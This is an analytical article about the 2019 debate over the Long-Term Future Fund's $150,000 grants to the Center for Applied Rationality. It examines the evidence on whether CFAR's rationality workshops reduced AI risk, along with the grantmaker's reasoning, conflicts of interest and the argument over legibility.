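# Whether rationality training reduces AI risk: the 2019 debate over funding the Center for Applied Rationality

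## CFAR, the Long-Term Future Fund and the evidence before 2019

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a US nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Some donors support it mainly to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a serious source of that risk, and clearer thinking would help the people trying to reduce it. In 2019 Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, twice recommended a $150,000 grant to CFAR, and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether the money would affect AI risk.

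The Fund pools donations. Rice and Naik, in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, list it as one of four Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Volunteer managers recommended the Fund's grants, and in 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) checked the recommendations and paid them. Someone who gave to the Fund could leave the judgement about CFAR to its managers. Whoever made that judgement, though, had to accept four separate claims:

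1. The training improves people's reasoning or their choice of career.
2. This brings people into AI safety work, or makes them better at it.
3. That work lowers the risk from AI.
4. An extra donation causes more of it.

The grant's value depends on all of these claims, so one weak claim limits it however strong the others are. Before 2019, CFAR had published a fair amount about the first two, but donors had much less evidence about the others.

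### What CFAR taught

According to CFAR's *Mission* page, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the organisation in 2012. AI was part of the motive. Rice and Naik quote a newspaper account in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk. Salamon, who was then working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, volunteered in 2011 to find a way round the problem.

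CFAR's general introductory course, the mainline workshop, lasted four days and usually had around 30 participants. Instructors taught techniques that people could apply to their own lives. One was to spend five timed minutes trying to solve a problem as soon as you notice it matters. Another, goal factoring, was to list the goals a course of action serves and ask whether something else would serve them better.

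Double Crux, a method for handling disagreements, is a good example of the style. Suppose Ann thinks that middle school students should wear uniforms and Ben thinks they shouldn't. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about, and that would change either person's mind about uniforms if that person turned out to be wrong about it. CFAR's example is that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes. Ann believes this and would stop supporting uniforms if she learned it was false, while Ben doesn't believe it and would start supporting them if he learned it was true. They still disagree, but they now agree about what would settle the matter. If the second statement is too vague to check, they repeat the exercise until they reach one that somebody could research, such as whether bullying falls when a school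 introduces uniforms.

Under CFAR's instructions, the two people first define their terms. Each lists possible cruxes alone before they compare notes, and at the end each imagines the answer going the wrong way and asks whether it would really change their mind. CFAR acknowledged that finding the crux was the weakest part of the method. Some people can't break a belief down any further, and others hold a view for eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. In *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, Sabien labelled the material "Preliminary/tentative". The case for the method rested on the instructors' experience, and CFAR asked readers to send in anecdotes.

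### The turn towards AI safety

CFAR at first described itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it would teach people to think and leave them to choose what to work on. In December 2016, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would give this up and concentrate on the small groups of people tackling existential risk, including machine learning researchers and students in the EA movement. She thought AI safety was limited more by how well people reasoned together than by how many of them endorsed the cause.

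Some supporters disliked the change. In the replies to Salamon (2016), *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, one annual donor expected to stop giving. The donor argued that staff who had made AI risk their official priority would be tempted to discover and teach only those methods of reasoning that made AI risk look like the top priority. The donor added that someone working on global warming can check the temperature, but a layperson cannot tell whether work on AI risk is failing. Another reader answered that people who know they share a goal can plan around each other, and that a publicly neutral CFAR would lose this advantage. Salamon promised that CFAR would still give participants the information they would want from their own starting point, even when staff thought that information was misleading.

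The donor's worry is arguably important because it affects how to read the later evidence.

Counting the participants who took up AI safety work after a workshop doesn't show whether the workshop improved their reasoning. They may instead have been persuaded by spending several days with people who already did that work.

CFAR had run AI programmes before the announcement. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR ran and MIRI funded, began in 2015 as a three-week training for prospective AI safety researchers. A Workshop on AI Safety Strategy and a course for machine learning researchers followed. In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop, aimed at programmers, and Rice and Naik count seven more that year. AIRCS mixed CFAR-style material with sessions on forecasting, where the technical problems lie, and possible research paths. CFAR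 also kept running its mainline workshops, partly because it needed the fees.

### Whether participants changed

The most detailed evidence on the first claim comes from *2015 Longitudinal Study*, a survey by Keys, a CFAR research associate. Everyone who attended a mainline workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 received a questionnaire about a week beforehand. Of the 196 people who completed it, 135 (69%) completed a second one, on average 361 days later. The study had no control group. Keys explained that a randomised design would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year.

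Keys reported the changes as effect sizes (*d*), which are the average change divided by the spread of scores before the workshop. A *d* of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the original group to about its 62nd percentile.

| Area | Statistically significant change (*d*) | No significant change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Satisfaction with work 0.36; feeling less stuck 0.31; happiness 0.19; life satisfaction 0.17; satisfaction with romantic life 0.15 | Satisfaction with social life 0.11; social support 0.11 |
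| Personality | Conscientiousness 0.24; belief in one's own ability to solve problems 0.16; emotional stability 0.13; extraversion 0.12 | Agreeableness 0.09; belief that one can change 0.07; openness 0.01; perfectionism −0.07 |
| Behaviour | Emotions help more than hinder 0.41; finding useful techniques 0.34 | Logic puzzle 0.19; useful conversations 0.02 |
| Productivity | Effective approaches to projects 0.45; motivation at work 0.24 | Efficiency 0.21; income 0.05; hours worked −0.10 |

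Keys advised readers to give less weight to the two largest effects. CFAR teaches people to plan for obstacles and get their emotions to work for them, and Keys noted that participants therefore go home knowing which answer looks good.

The study had no control group, but Keys examined other possible problems with its results. If everyone who skipped the second survey had stayed the same, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones. Extra reminders raised the response rate for the last two workshops to 88%, and the average effect there was no smaller. Conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 a year among people in their twenties, compared with the 0.24 increase in the study. The hardest problem to rule out is that people may sign up at a low point and recover anyway. Keys could only poll colleagues about this, and the five who answered thought on average that participants arrived at a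 very slightly high point, though this is weak evidence, as the respondents themselves stressed.

So something probably did change for many of these people, but it is unclear whether they reasoned better. The survey tested four reasoning errors. To avoid practice effects, it gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left too few answers to detect three of the errors, even before the training. On the fourth, a logic puzzle, the share of correct answers rose from 34% to 43%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Keys also said that the study did not focus on how well participants form beliefs or on their impact on the world, which a donor worried about AI would most want to know. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012 and found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could solve problems, but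 Keys warned that testing many outcomes on a small sample makes false positives more likely.

Other researchers have shown that short training can improve judgement. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a training module that took less than an hour. Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that over four years the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with no training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Morewedge, Yoon, Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a single session with either a computer game or an instructional video about common biases. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at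 least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% both times.

These results make it more plausible that a four-day workshop could teach people something lasting, but they don't show that CFAR's did. Both teams trained people on a narrow skill and tested it on questions with known answers. CFAR taught different material, and a question like whether a mathematician should leave academia to work on AI safety has no known answer.

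### Whether they moved into AI safety work

CFAR's evidence for the second claim began with individual stories. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) described Jessica Taylor, who came to a workshop in January 2015 planning to do machine learning research at Google. She spent much of the workshop thinking about her career, using goal factoring and talking with staff and participants, and joined MIRI that August. She later led one of its two research agendas. Taylor guessed that she would probably have joined MIRI eventually without the workshop, but gave a 10% to 50% chance that she never would have. She also thought that CFAR had made her 15% to 20% more productive.

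Without CFAR, therefore, there would have been some delay and a modest chance that the field would have lost a researcher. Preventing that could still be very valuable if the researcher is good enough. But CFAR chose these cases because they were successes, and the estimates are based on the participants' own recollections.

CFAR's 2017 impact report tried to count such cases systematically. Staff surveyed alumni in 2016 and 2017 and credited a person with an "increase in expected impact" (IEI) if the person seemed to be on a high-impact path, the path seemed substantially better than the old one, and CFAR seemed to have played a significant role in the change. Of 894 alumni, 159 qualified. They included 15 people who had worked or collaborated with MIRI and 28 who had taken steps towards a technical AI safety career but had no job or track record in it yet. Another 32 qualified mainly as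 donors, for whom the minimum was $5,000 to effective charities or a plan to give 5% of income. Another 13 qualified for work with CFAR or its summer programmes for students.

CFAR staff then gave each increase a weight from 0.1 to 10. By this measure, participants in the AI-focused programmes gained about 3.3 times as much as those in mainline workshops. That figure is the average of 3.7, the ratio when every programme a person had attended got full credit for that person's gain, and 2.9, the ratio when only the first programme got credit. AIRCS had not yet begun, so the ratio does not cover it.

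Relying heavily on the 3.3 figure would be a mistake. The staff who ran the programmes also decided whom to count and how to score them, and they acknowledged that real differences in impact span more than the hundredfold range of their scale. Someone with a top score might have received 10, 80 or 200 on an uncapped scale, which would have changed the total considerably. More importantly, the AI programmes attracted people who were already interested in AI.

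The same difficulty runs through the three strongest predictors of an IEI:

- Among those with an IEI, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or attended a recent alumni workshop, against 7% of the other survey respondents.
- Among those with an IEI, 29% said they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, against 7% of the others.
- Of people already involved in the EA or rationality communities before their first workshop, 32% had an IEI, against 14% of newcomers.

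Each figure could reflect a real effect. More time with CFAR could do more good, a move could put people near jobs and collaborators, and training could work best on those who already care about the problem. But selection could explain the figures equally well, because keen people go to more events, are readier to move, and were already heading for this kind of work. Moving may even be a result of the new career, since MIRI's office was in Berkeley. CFAR itself noted that the predictors need not be causes. Separating the two explanations would require comparing participants with equally promising applicants who didn't get a place.

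For follow-up interviews, CFAR staff approached 29 of the alumni they considered most impactful and asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing. They wrote profiles of 22, leaving out five whose paths CFAR seemed not to have affected much. They judged that 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as a new hire brings to an EA organisation. Yet all 12 of those working directly on AI safety had known about the topic before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. In these profiles, CFAR seems to have helped people already close to the field make up their minds more than it brought in new recruits. That can be valuable, but what they would have done without CFAR is harder to establish.

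The evidence could have understated or overstated CFAR's effect. About half the alumni never answered the survey, so CFAR may have missed some successes, but interviews with successful alumni would miss anyone CFAR had drawn away from better work. The count was also based largely on career changes, which fits poorly with Salamon's argument that AI safety needed better thinking more than it needed more people. CFAR designed its 2016 course for machine learning researchers to make them think more carefully about AI's effects, but admitted that it found the results difficult to assess.

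The LessWrong forum post *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* objected that IEI relied on people's retrospective stories and that CFAR had invented it, so nobody could compare the workshops with other training. Keys replied that standard psychological measures were a useful sanity check, but that they were only loosely related to what CFAR cared about and too noisy to show whether one workshop had gone better than the last.

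### What an outside funder made of it

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with a programme on AI risk, recommended $1,035,000 over two years to CFAR. Of this, $120,000 was for a summer programme for mathematically gifted high school students in Europe, and the rest was for workshops and organisational improvements. Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in recruitment. It believed CFAR had already had some success in drawing talented people into work on AI risk and other EA causes, and found it plausible that the workshops had helped bring about the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk.

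It made the grant even though it considered CFAR's management and operations below the standard it normally expected and had seen only limited improvement in two years. It hoped that money for salaries, operations staff and accounting would fix some of this. It also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in machine learning, and it was very unsure how valuable they would be to the field.

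Open Philanthropy thought that the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program had succeeded in recruiting researchers for MIRI, and when it decided on the grant it guessed that this recruiting might be quite valuable. After finishing a separate evaluation of MIRI, it put the value substantially lower, though it remained quite unsure. It could do this without changing its view of CFAR as a recruiter. A donor can accept the second claim in the chain, that CFAR brings people into AI safety work, and still doubt the third, that their work lowers the risk. A survey of CFAR's alumni could not resolve that doubt, because it is about the effect of the research.

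The effect of an extra donation depended on when it arrived. In 2016 Open Philanthropy understood that CFAR was short of funds, with very small reserves after a poor winter fundraiser, and thought other donors were unlikely to fund the improvements on that scale. Two years later CFAR's finances were stronger. Rice and Naik record that its 2017 fundraiser brought in $759,829 against a target of $740,000, and that in January 2018 Open Philanthropy gave another $1,000,000 over two years for general support. General support also pays for the mainline workshops and the office as well as the AI programmes, so even a donor who believed the ratio of 3.3 could not multiply a gift by it without knowing which activities the extra money would expand.

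## The April 2019 grant: Habryka's case and the first objections

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The largest, an unrestricted grant of $150,000, was to CFAR, and no other recipient got more than $70,000. The Fund had unexpectedly received a donation of about $715,000 during the round, so the managers had reopened applications for two weeks.

CEA eventually paid $875,150 to 21 recipients, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). CFAR received its full amount. Two recommended grants were dropped for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. A $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who wanted to work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. A private donor decided to fund the other, $28,000 for copies of a novel, before CEA had reached a decision.

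### How the managers chose

The Fund had almost 100 applications and five voting managers. Habryka described their method in reply to a reader. The managers and two advisers each scored applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, mostly independently, and abstained if they had a conflict of interest. They then discussed every application that at least one person liked, contacted applicants and referees, and revised their scores. Almost every successful application ended up with at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

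Some managers disliked adding up scores, because it favours a grant that everyone finds vaguely good over one that somebody finds excellent. Late in the review, the managers tried another method. Each could allocate 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed a grant. Each also proposed grants for 45% of the budget, and the managers added up these proposals until the money ran out. The new result differed by one grant added and one removed, and they used this second version.

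If the budget was close to the total the managers recommended, one manager's 15% share was about $138,000. That is slightly less than the CFAR grant, so Habryka probably had some support from his colleagues, but he didn't publish the votes. The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the explanation for it, so the public case for CFAR is Habryka's own and may not be what persuaded the others.

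### Three ways the workshops might have helped

Habryka thought that CFAR's mainline workshops had done a lot of good, and he gave three pathways: training, recruitment and epistemic norms.

Training and recruitment match the first two claims that a donor to CFAR had to accept. Habryka said that some participants, many of them already working on existential risk, had become much more competent and so more effective in their jobs. He said others had gone from being passive members of the EA and rationality communities to having strong social ties with people working on existential risk. He gave no numbers for either group, but his description of recruitment fits CFAR's own 2017 interviews, in which all the alumni working on AI safety had known about the topic before they came to CFAR.

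He wrote most about epistemic norms, a group's shared standards for good reasoning and discussion. His example was Double Crux, whose spread he thought had improved how people in these communities passed on ideas, judged them and decided which projects to support. He thought such norms might account for most of the two communities' value. He argued that science works in a similar way, because scientists share an understanding of what counts as valid evidence.

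He then applied this to AI. The early arguments for AI risk were hard to test with experiments or data, and someone who trusts only those would probably have dismissed them. Habryka believed the arguments still held up as logic and philosophy and drew on good models of technological progress and game theory. But they could gain support only if there was a group of people with the skills and habits to produce and evaluate such arguments and discuss them at length, and CFAR had helped to create that group.

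If this is right, CFAR's surveys missed much of what it achieved, since the questions were about individuals' own lives and careers. The claim is also much harder to check. People at MIRI were already worried about AI before CFAR existed. CFAR may have helped the arguments spread, but it can't explain why anyone first took them seriously. CFAR also wasn't alone in teaching these norms. In the same report, Habryka listed MIRI's work on the LessWrong forum and on Yudkowsky's essays and fiction, along with CFAR, among the main reasons that the existential risk community existed. If CFAR had closed in 2014, people might have learned much the same habits from the forum and Yudkowsky's writing.

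Better evidence was possible in principle, but Habryka offered none of it in April. Someone could have compared groups with many CFAR alumni to similar groups with few, and recorded how often disagreements in each ended with somebody changing their mind. They could also have scored both groups' forecasts on questions with known answers, as the Good Judgment Project did to test its training. The most useful test would have been whether the community had rejected bad arguments that sounded as strange as the one for AI risk. A group that accepts every clever argument will also accept the correct ones, so accepting AI risk is weak evidence of good judgement.

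The same norms could also lead a group to accept a wrong argument. Experiments sometimes force scientists to give up a theory they all find convincing, and a community that reasons without experiments lacks this check. It may also attract people who already find its arguments persuasive, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the arguments are right. One of CFAR's donors had warned in 2016 of a similar bias in what its staff would teach.

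People should still consider arguments they cannot test. A disaster that has never happened leaves no data, and anyone who waits for data will be too late to prevent it. Some group has to judge these arguments by other means, preferably one that is good at it. But Habryka's example shows the value of CFAR's norms only if the arguments for AI risk are sound, so it should persuade donors who already accept those arguments much more than donors who don't.

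### His doubts about CFAR's future

Habryka praised CFAR's past work but was unsure that it could continue. He wrote that all of the founding staff and many other early employees had left, and that he expected organisations to get a lot worse when that happened. He had thought that Anna Salamon, one of the founders, was much less involved in CFAR's direction, but became less certain after talking to her.

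The remaining staff didn't seem interested in running more introductory workshops or very excited about improving them, though Habryka thought these workshops were probably one of the best things CFAR could do. He also believed that CFAR was struggling to hire very talented people, which matters more for CFAR than for most employers because its instructors are supposed to exemplify the skills they teach. In her grant application, Lee said she thought most former CFAR employees had left because of burnout. Habryka added that, as far as he knew, CFAR had never had enough money to pay high salaries.

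Habryka's most serious doubt was about what participants learned. CFAR's official material had always been largely about personal productivity and achieving one's goals. The original staff cared a great deal about working out what was true, and participants picked this up from small conversations and the general culture. The newer staff seemed to care less about it. If they continued to focus on productivity, he expected CFAR to lose much of the benefit he valued most.

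This weakens the case for the grant more than Habryka acknowledged. On his account, the most valuable part of a workshop came from particular people rather than the curriculum. Most of those people had left. A good record from 2014 or 2015 is therefore weak evidence about a 2019 workshop, even if the timetable and handbook are the same.

### Why he recommended the money anyway

One reason for the grant was the AIRCS workshops for programmers. Habryka liked them, partly because they let CFAR develop material almost entirely about reasoning well. He expected MIRI to pay for them whatever the Fund did, so the grant would not directly lead to more workshops. But they needed CFAR to exist and supply instructors.

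The more urgent reason was that CFAR was short of money. It had skipped its usual autumn fundraiser in 2018 because of mistakes over a panel it had set up to handle disputes among alumni. The panel, made up of three volunteers, had advised that CFAR did not need to ban a man who had taken part in its events. After he was accused online that year of repeated consent violations, CFAR banned him provisionally, disbanded the panel and apologised. In a longer account in 2019, CFAR acknowledged that it had enough evidence to notice much earlier that he might be harmful. It had let him attend and assist at several events, and it suspected that this had given him social legitimacy.

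According to Habryka, CFAR's staff felt it would be in poor taste to ask the community for donations before they had investigated and published what went wrong. He agreed, and thought CFAR had handled the aftermath quite well overall. But one critic later complained that CFAR's first responses had made its mistakes look milder than they were, and that several people had to press its leaders for a fuller account.

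Habryka thought there was a good chance that, without a grant, CFAR would have to lay off much of its staff or do something else it could not undo. He had not had time to assess its prospects. The $150,000 would let CFAR avoid drastic cuts until the next grant round, and he planned to learn more by then.

So the grant mainly gave CFAR more time. That can be sensible even if you have doubts about an organisation, because you can stop funding it later but can't easily reassemble a team that has dispersed. But it depends on the cuts being as likely and as permanent as Habryka feared, and on nobody else stepping in. The grant was about a fifth of what CFAR had raised in its 2017 fundraiser, and Open Philanthropy's latest two-year grant still had months to run. Habryka published no figures for CFAR's reserves or running costs, so readers had to take his word for how close it was to layoffs. The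 extra time also helps only if the funder uses it to learn something. When another reader asked what success would look like for each grant, Habryka replied that the managers had too little time for proper follow-ups and would mostly look at past results when a recipient applied again.

### The argument over conditions

In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund report, one reader quoted Habryka's doubts and asked why they had led to a large, unrestricted grant. The reader suggested that a smaller grant might push CFAR to cover its own costs, and asked what Habryka would learn before the next round if CFAR used the money to carry on as usual.

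A CFAR donor disagreed that CFAR should support itself through workshop fees. The donor thought most of CFAR's expected value came from results its track record didn't measure, and gave mainly because CFAR might improve the reasoning of people who could influence existential risk, including mainstream AI researchers with no interest in the EA or rationality communities. The donor thought free workshops were important for attracting the most influential of these researchers.

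The first reader agreed that living entirely on fees was a poor goal, but wanted CFAR to have a "survival mode" in which fees would pay for a core staff and basic operations, so that a bad year of fundraising would hurt it less. This seems right, and it would have helped in 2018. But the more CFAR relies on fees, the more it has to recruit people who can pay instead of offering free places, and those who can pay may not be the people whose decisions affect AI.

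The donor's argument also has a weakness. It places the value in results outside the track record, so a poor track record can never count against it. A donor who thinks this way still needs other evidence, such as whether influential AI researchers accept the invitations and whether any of them later change what they work on.

Habryka answered that he was still quite positive about CFAR. He thought its total impact had been very large and easily worth the cost, and that "whatever allowed CFAR to have a historical impact did not break".

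Habryka considered attaching conditions to the grant for quite a while, but decided against it because he thought funders should rarely do this unless they know in close detail how an organisation works. In his view, changes that look easy from outside are often hard for good reasons. Conditions can also set the two sides against each other, so that the recipient does the least it can to qualify and becomes less open about its problems. He preferred to give money freely and tell the recipient what would earn it more.

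He expected to talk to most of CFAR's staff over the following weeks, and then to do one of three things:

- recommend a set of changes, with funding conditional on them
- decide that CFAR needed no more money from the Fund
- accept that CFAR's plans made sense and that it should have enough money to carry them out

The first possibility is consistent with his argument against conditions, because by then he would have had the detailed knowledge he lacked when he made that argument.

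A second, blunter critic said that if CFAR needed grants like this to survive, the Fund should insist that it cut staff, and that the money "definitely shouldn't be unrestricted". The comment attacked many of the grants at once, and Habryka found it uncharitable but thought it raised really good questions. Restricting the money would have been less effective than the critic assumed. If the Fund had paid only for the programmer workshops, for instance, MIRI could have spent less on them, leaving CFAR's other activities no better off. A staffing condition would have had more effect, but Habryka was trying to prevent staff cuts.

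The first reader suggested that the crux was whether the source of CFAR's past impact had already broken. Habryka agreed that this would probably be the crux if he ended up supporting CFAR. Neither specified the source. It could have been the format, four days of exercises with other thoughtful people, which had survived, or the founders, in which case most of it was gone. It could also have been the timing, since CFAR started when these communities were small and a few workshops could reach many of their most active members. Habryka's own doubts mostly suggest it was the founders, which makes his optimism harder to justify. Still, he was deciding whether to keep CFAR going for a few months, so he only needed a reasonable chance that it would recover.

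### The book grant and the standard of evidence

The CFAR grant seems to have been less controversial in April than some of the Fund's other grants. One commenter, who had read or skimmed more than 180 comments, listed four grants, totalling $138,000, about which several people had unresolved concerns. CFAR's was not among them. But the commenter did include CFAR among three established organisations that donors or larger funders could have found without the Fund's help.

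The sharpest demand for evidence was about a grant less than a fifth the size of CFAR's. The Fund had recommended $28,000 for printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Yudkowsky in which the characters reason scientifically about magic. The organisers of two mathematics olympiads would give the copies as prizes to about 650 participants, at roughly $43 per participant.

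A reader argued that this failed EA's own standard of using evidence and careful analysis instead of doing what feels right. The reader saw nothing to show that the books were among the best uses of $28,000. Olympiad medallists could presumably reason well already, and if the aim was to interest them in EA, there were cheaper books about it and a free talk online. The reader accepted that a fund might take risks, but thought that a grant made without data needed especially strong reasoning. Newcomers might also not realise that a fund that EA organisations recommended made grants this risky.

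Habryka replied that he wanted to help very able people think better, not recruit teenagers to EA, which he said would be wrong. He added that the Fund couldn't simply substitute another book, since the organisers had agreed to this one partly because they had read and liked it. In general, he thought a funder should back whatever it believes is most effective, even when the evidence is hard to convey to others, and then work hard to explain its reasons and look for counterarguments. He thought his case was strong enough for someone familiar with this kind of work, though it might not convince a completely independent observer.

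A fund that acts only on evidence it can easily publish will miss good opportunities, particularly new ones. But most donors to a pooled fund are fairly independent observers, and they most need to know whether its managers have good judgement. Habryka's main evidence was that a substantial number of leading people in the community had come to it through the book. By his own estimate hundreds of thousands of people had read it, but he didn't say how many of them had gone on to do nothing related to AI or the long-term future. CFAR's success stories also leave out how many participants did nothing related to either.

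The reader's objection therefore also applies to the CFAR grant, which was more than five times as large. CFAR may have faced less criticism because it had at least published surveys and case studies, and perhaps also because workshops sound more respectable than fan fiction. Habryka told another critic that how weird a project seems is a poor guide to its impact, and this should apply equally to projects that seem normal. The question of how much an outsider should be able to check came up again after his August recommendation, this time about CFAR itself.

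### Habryka's conflict of interest

In a note he added to the CFAR writeup, Habryka disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee. He ran LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR but did its own fundraising and hiring. He said he felt no pressure to hold back criticism of CFAR as an organisation, but was slightly more hesitant to criticise individuals there harshly because he worked one floor away from them.

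His long list of doubts suggests that he was being honest about this, but the conflict could have affected his judgement in other ways. He knew CFAR's staff and shared many of their ideas about good reasoning, and the first of his three pathways was that CFAR had spread good ideas about reasoning. An outsider might have criticised CFAR less harshly and still been less impressed by its history.

Later in 2019 a reader asked how the managers dealt with such conflicts. Habryka explained that a manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, described it in the spreadsheet. The others then decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote, and any of them could veto a grant. If the conflicted manager's vote had affected the decision, the managers described the conflict in the published writeup. Sometimes they added a second writeup by someone with less of a conflict.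 The reader found this reassuring and wished the main report had included it.

The April grant to CFAR came with a disclosure but no second writeup, and Habryka did not state whether he had voted. A second opinion would have been useful on the largest grant of the round, especially since so much of the case for it rested on his personal impressions.

The managers had no detailed written policy on conflicts of interest at the time. Habryka mentioned that CEA was drafting stricter rules about managers who recommend grants to their own organisations or to closely related ones. *Request for Feedback* (Habryka 2020), published in February, contained a draft policy for the Fund to supplement CEA's. In the discussion, Habryka favoured being very open about conflicts but saw strong arguments for being slow to exclude managers from decisions.

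## The August 2019 recommendation and the dispute over measuring CFAR's impact

In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended another $150,000 for CFAR. Before CEA had finished its checks, a private donor offered to give the money instead, and the Fund withdrew the recommendation. It therefore paid only the April grant. Habryka had already written his explanation, so the Fund published it anyway.

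The CFAR grant would have been the largest of the round, about twice the size of the next one. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) records $415,697 paid to 13 other grantees. (The forum announcement gave a total of $439,197, but the grants it listed add up to $409,197.)

If the Fund would otherwise have paid, the private donation gave CFAR no extra money but left the Fund with $150,000 for something else. When a reader asked about the next grant in line, Habryka guessed that it would have been about 60% as cost-effective as the round's average. On that guess, the donation was worth about $90,000 of average August grants. The August donation was consistent with an April comment in *long term future fund april 2019 grant decisions* (2019) that counted CFAR among the organisations other donors could find for themselves.

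### The figures in CFAR's application

CFAR's application gave donors more information than Habryka's April writeup had. CFAR expected to run or co-run over 100 days of workshops in 2019, including its mainline workshops, programmes to recruit programmers and mathematicians to AI safety organisations, and training for new instructors. It called recruitment its "most legible form of impact" and probably its most important. In 2016, by contrast, Salamon had put better reasoning ahead of recruitment.

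The first figure was that 27% of the people at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had attended a CFAR workshop. That shows CFAR was well connected in the field, but not much more. The Future of Life Institute ran the conference, and CFAR's workshops may have helped create the institute, so the guests may well have come from CFAR's own circles. Some may also have attended a workshop only after they started working on AI.

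CFAR also listed 24 graduates who later decided to work on AI safety: 16 at MIRI, three on OpenAI's safety team, two at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and one each at the research nonprofit Ought, Open Philanthropy and DeepMind's safety team. A commenter in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* put the alignment research community at fewer than 100 people, so even partial credit for 24 would be a considerable achievement. The same commenter mentioned that MIRI now kept its research private by default. Outsiders would therefore have had trouble judging whether recent research by two thirds of the people on the list lowered the risk from AI.

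CFAR estimated its influence on each person's decision, but these estimates were in a confidential section of the application. CFAR would have added 2.4 people to the field if it was decisive for 10% of the 24, and 12 if it was decisive for 50%. Jessica Taylor, one of CFAR's 2017 success stories, put the chance that she would never have joined MIRI without the workshop at 10% to 50%.

The 24 had attended CFAR's programmes before this grant, and other money had paid for those programmes. Dividing the $150,000 by these numbers, which gives between $12,500 and $62,500, therefore doesn't show what it cost CFAR to add a researcher. Since 2016 Open Philanthropy alone had committed about $1.9 million to CFAR's workshops, organisational improvements and general support. Dividing that sum gives roughly $160,000 to $800,000 per person. This isn't the true cost either, because some of the money was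 for future work, and the sum leaves out other donors, participants' fees and everything CFAR spent before 2016.

Even if the average were correct, a donor could not tell from it what the next $150,000 would buy. The money could be worth far more than the average if it prevented layoffs, or far less if CFAR would have run the same workshops without it.

Shared credit is also a problem. Elsewhere in the August post, Habryka called *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel from April's book grant, very likely the most important recruitment mechanism for productive alignment researchers. Some of the 24 had presumably read it. Giving the novel and the workshop each full credit for the same researcher would count that person twice.

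Ben West, a commenter, asked why *Crystal Society*, a novel much more directly about AI alignment, had been much less successful. Habryka twice put off answering for lack of time. Another commenter, Liam Donovan, suggested that the best recruitment books reach people who are only one or two steps from the next stage. CFAR's 2017 interviews suggest the same may be true of workshops.

### Habryka's argument about legibility

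Habryka said his views on CFAR's past work had not changed since April, but he was still confused about its long-term plans. He thought much of the difficulty came from CFAR's choice not to make itself legible, meaning easy for an outsider to understand, predict and check. The term comes from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*. In an example Habryka quoted, a natural forest may produce more than evenly spaced rows of spruce, but a government can tax the rows more easily.

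Habryka started with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that buys bednets and gives them to people in poor countries. Donors know what it will do next year. If he learned that AMF was spending 10% of its money on religious leaders who preach good ethical principles, he would feel that it had broken an agreement, even if the preaching did more good than the nets.

He then imagined an "AMF 2.0" whose staff could do whatever they thought best, such as handing out deworming pills, funding speculative medical research or going into politics. It couldn't tell donors its plans for next year because it wouldn't know them yet. A charity evaluator like GiveWell could not rely on trials of bednets to assess it, and would have to judge how well the staff think and its internal culture. Habryka thought CFAR needed this sort of evaluation, which is hard to convey to others except as "I trust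 the people in that organization to make good decisions."

Funders have limited time, so a charity that relies on small donations from strangers has to choose work it can explain quickly. A charity with a few large donors who follow it closely has more freedom, because it can explain its work at length.

The last step was Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. If donors reward a number, charities will drift towards work that raises it. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the charities that happen to score well get the money and grow. Habryka gave another example, of job applicants who get good at faking the signals an employer looks for once they know what those signals are. A charity can also get stuck with commitments it made only because they were easy to explain.

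Habryka thought CFAR was still less legible than it should be, because legible work also helps an organisation find out for itself whether it is having any effect.

The point about large donors does not fit the Fund neatly, because Habryka could spend hours talking to CFAR's staff but the people whose money he was allocating could not. They had to trust his assessment of CFAR's judgement. AMF 2.0 might be an excellent choice for a donor who knows its staff well but a poor one for other donors.

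### Whether this excuses the missing comparison group

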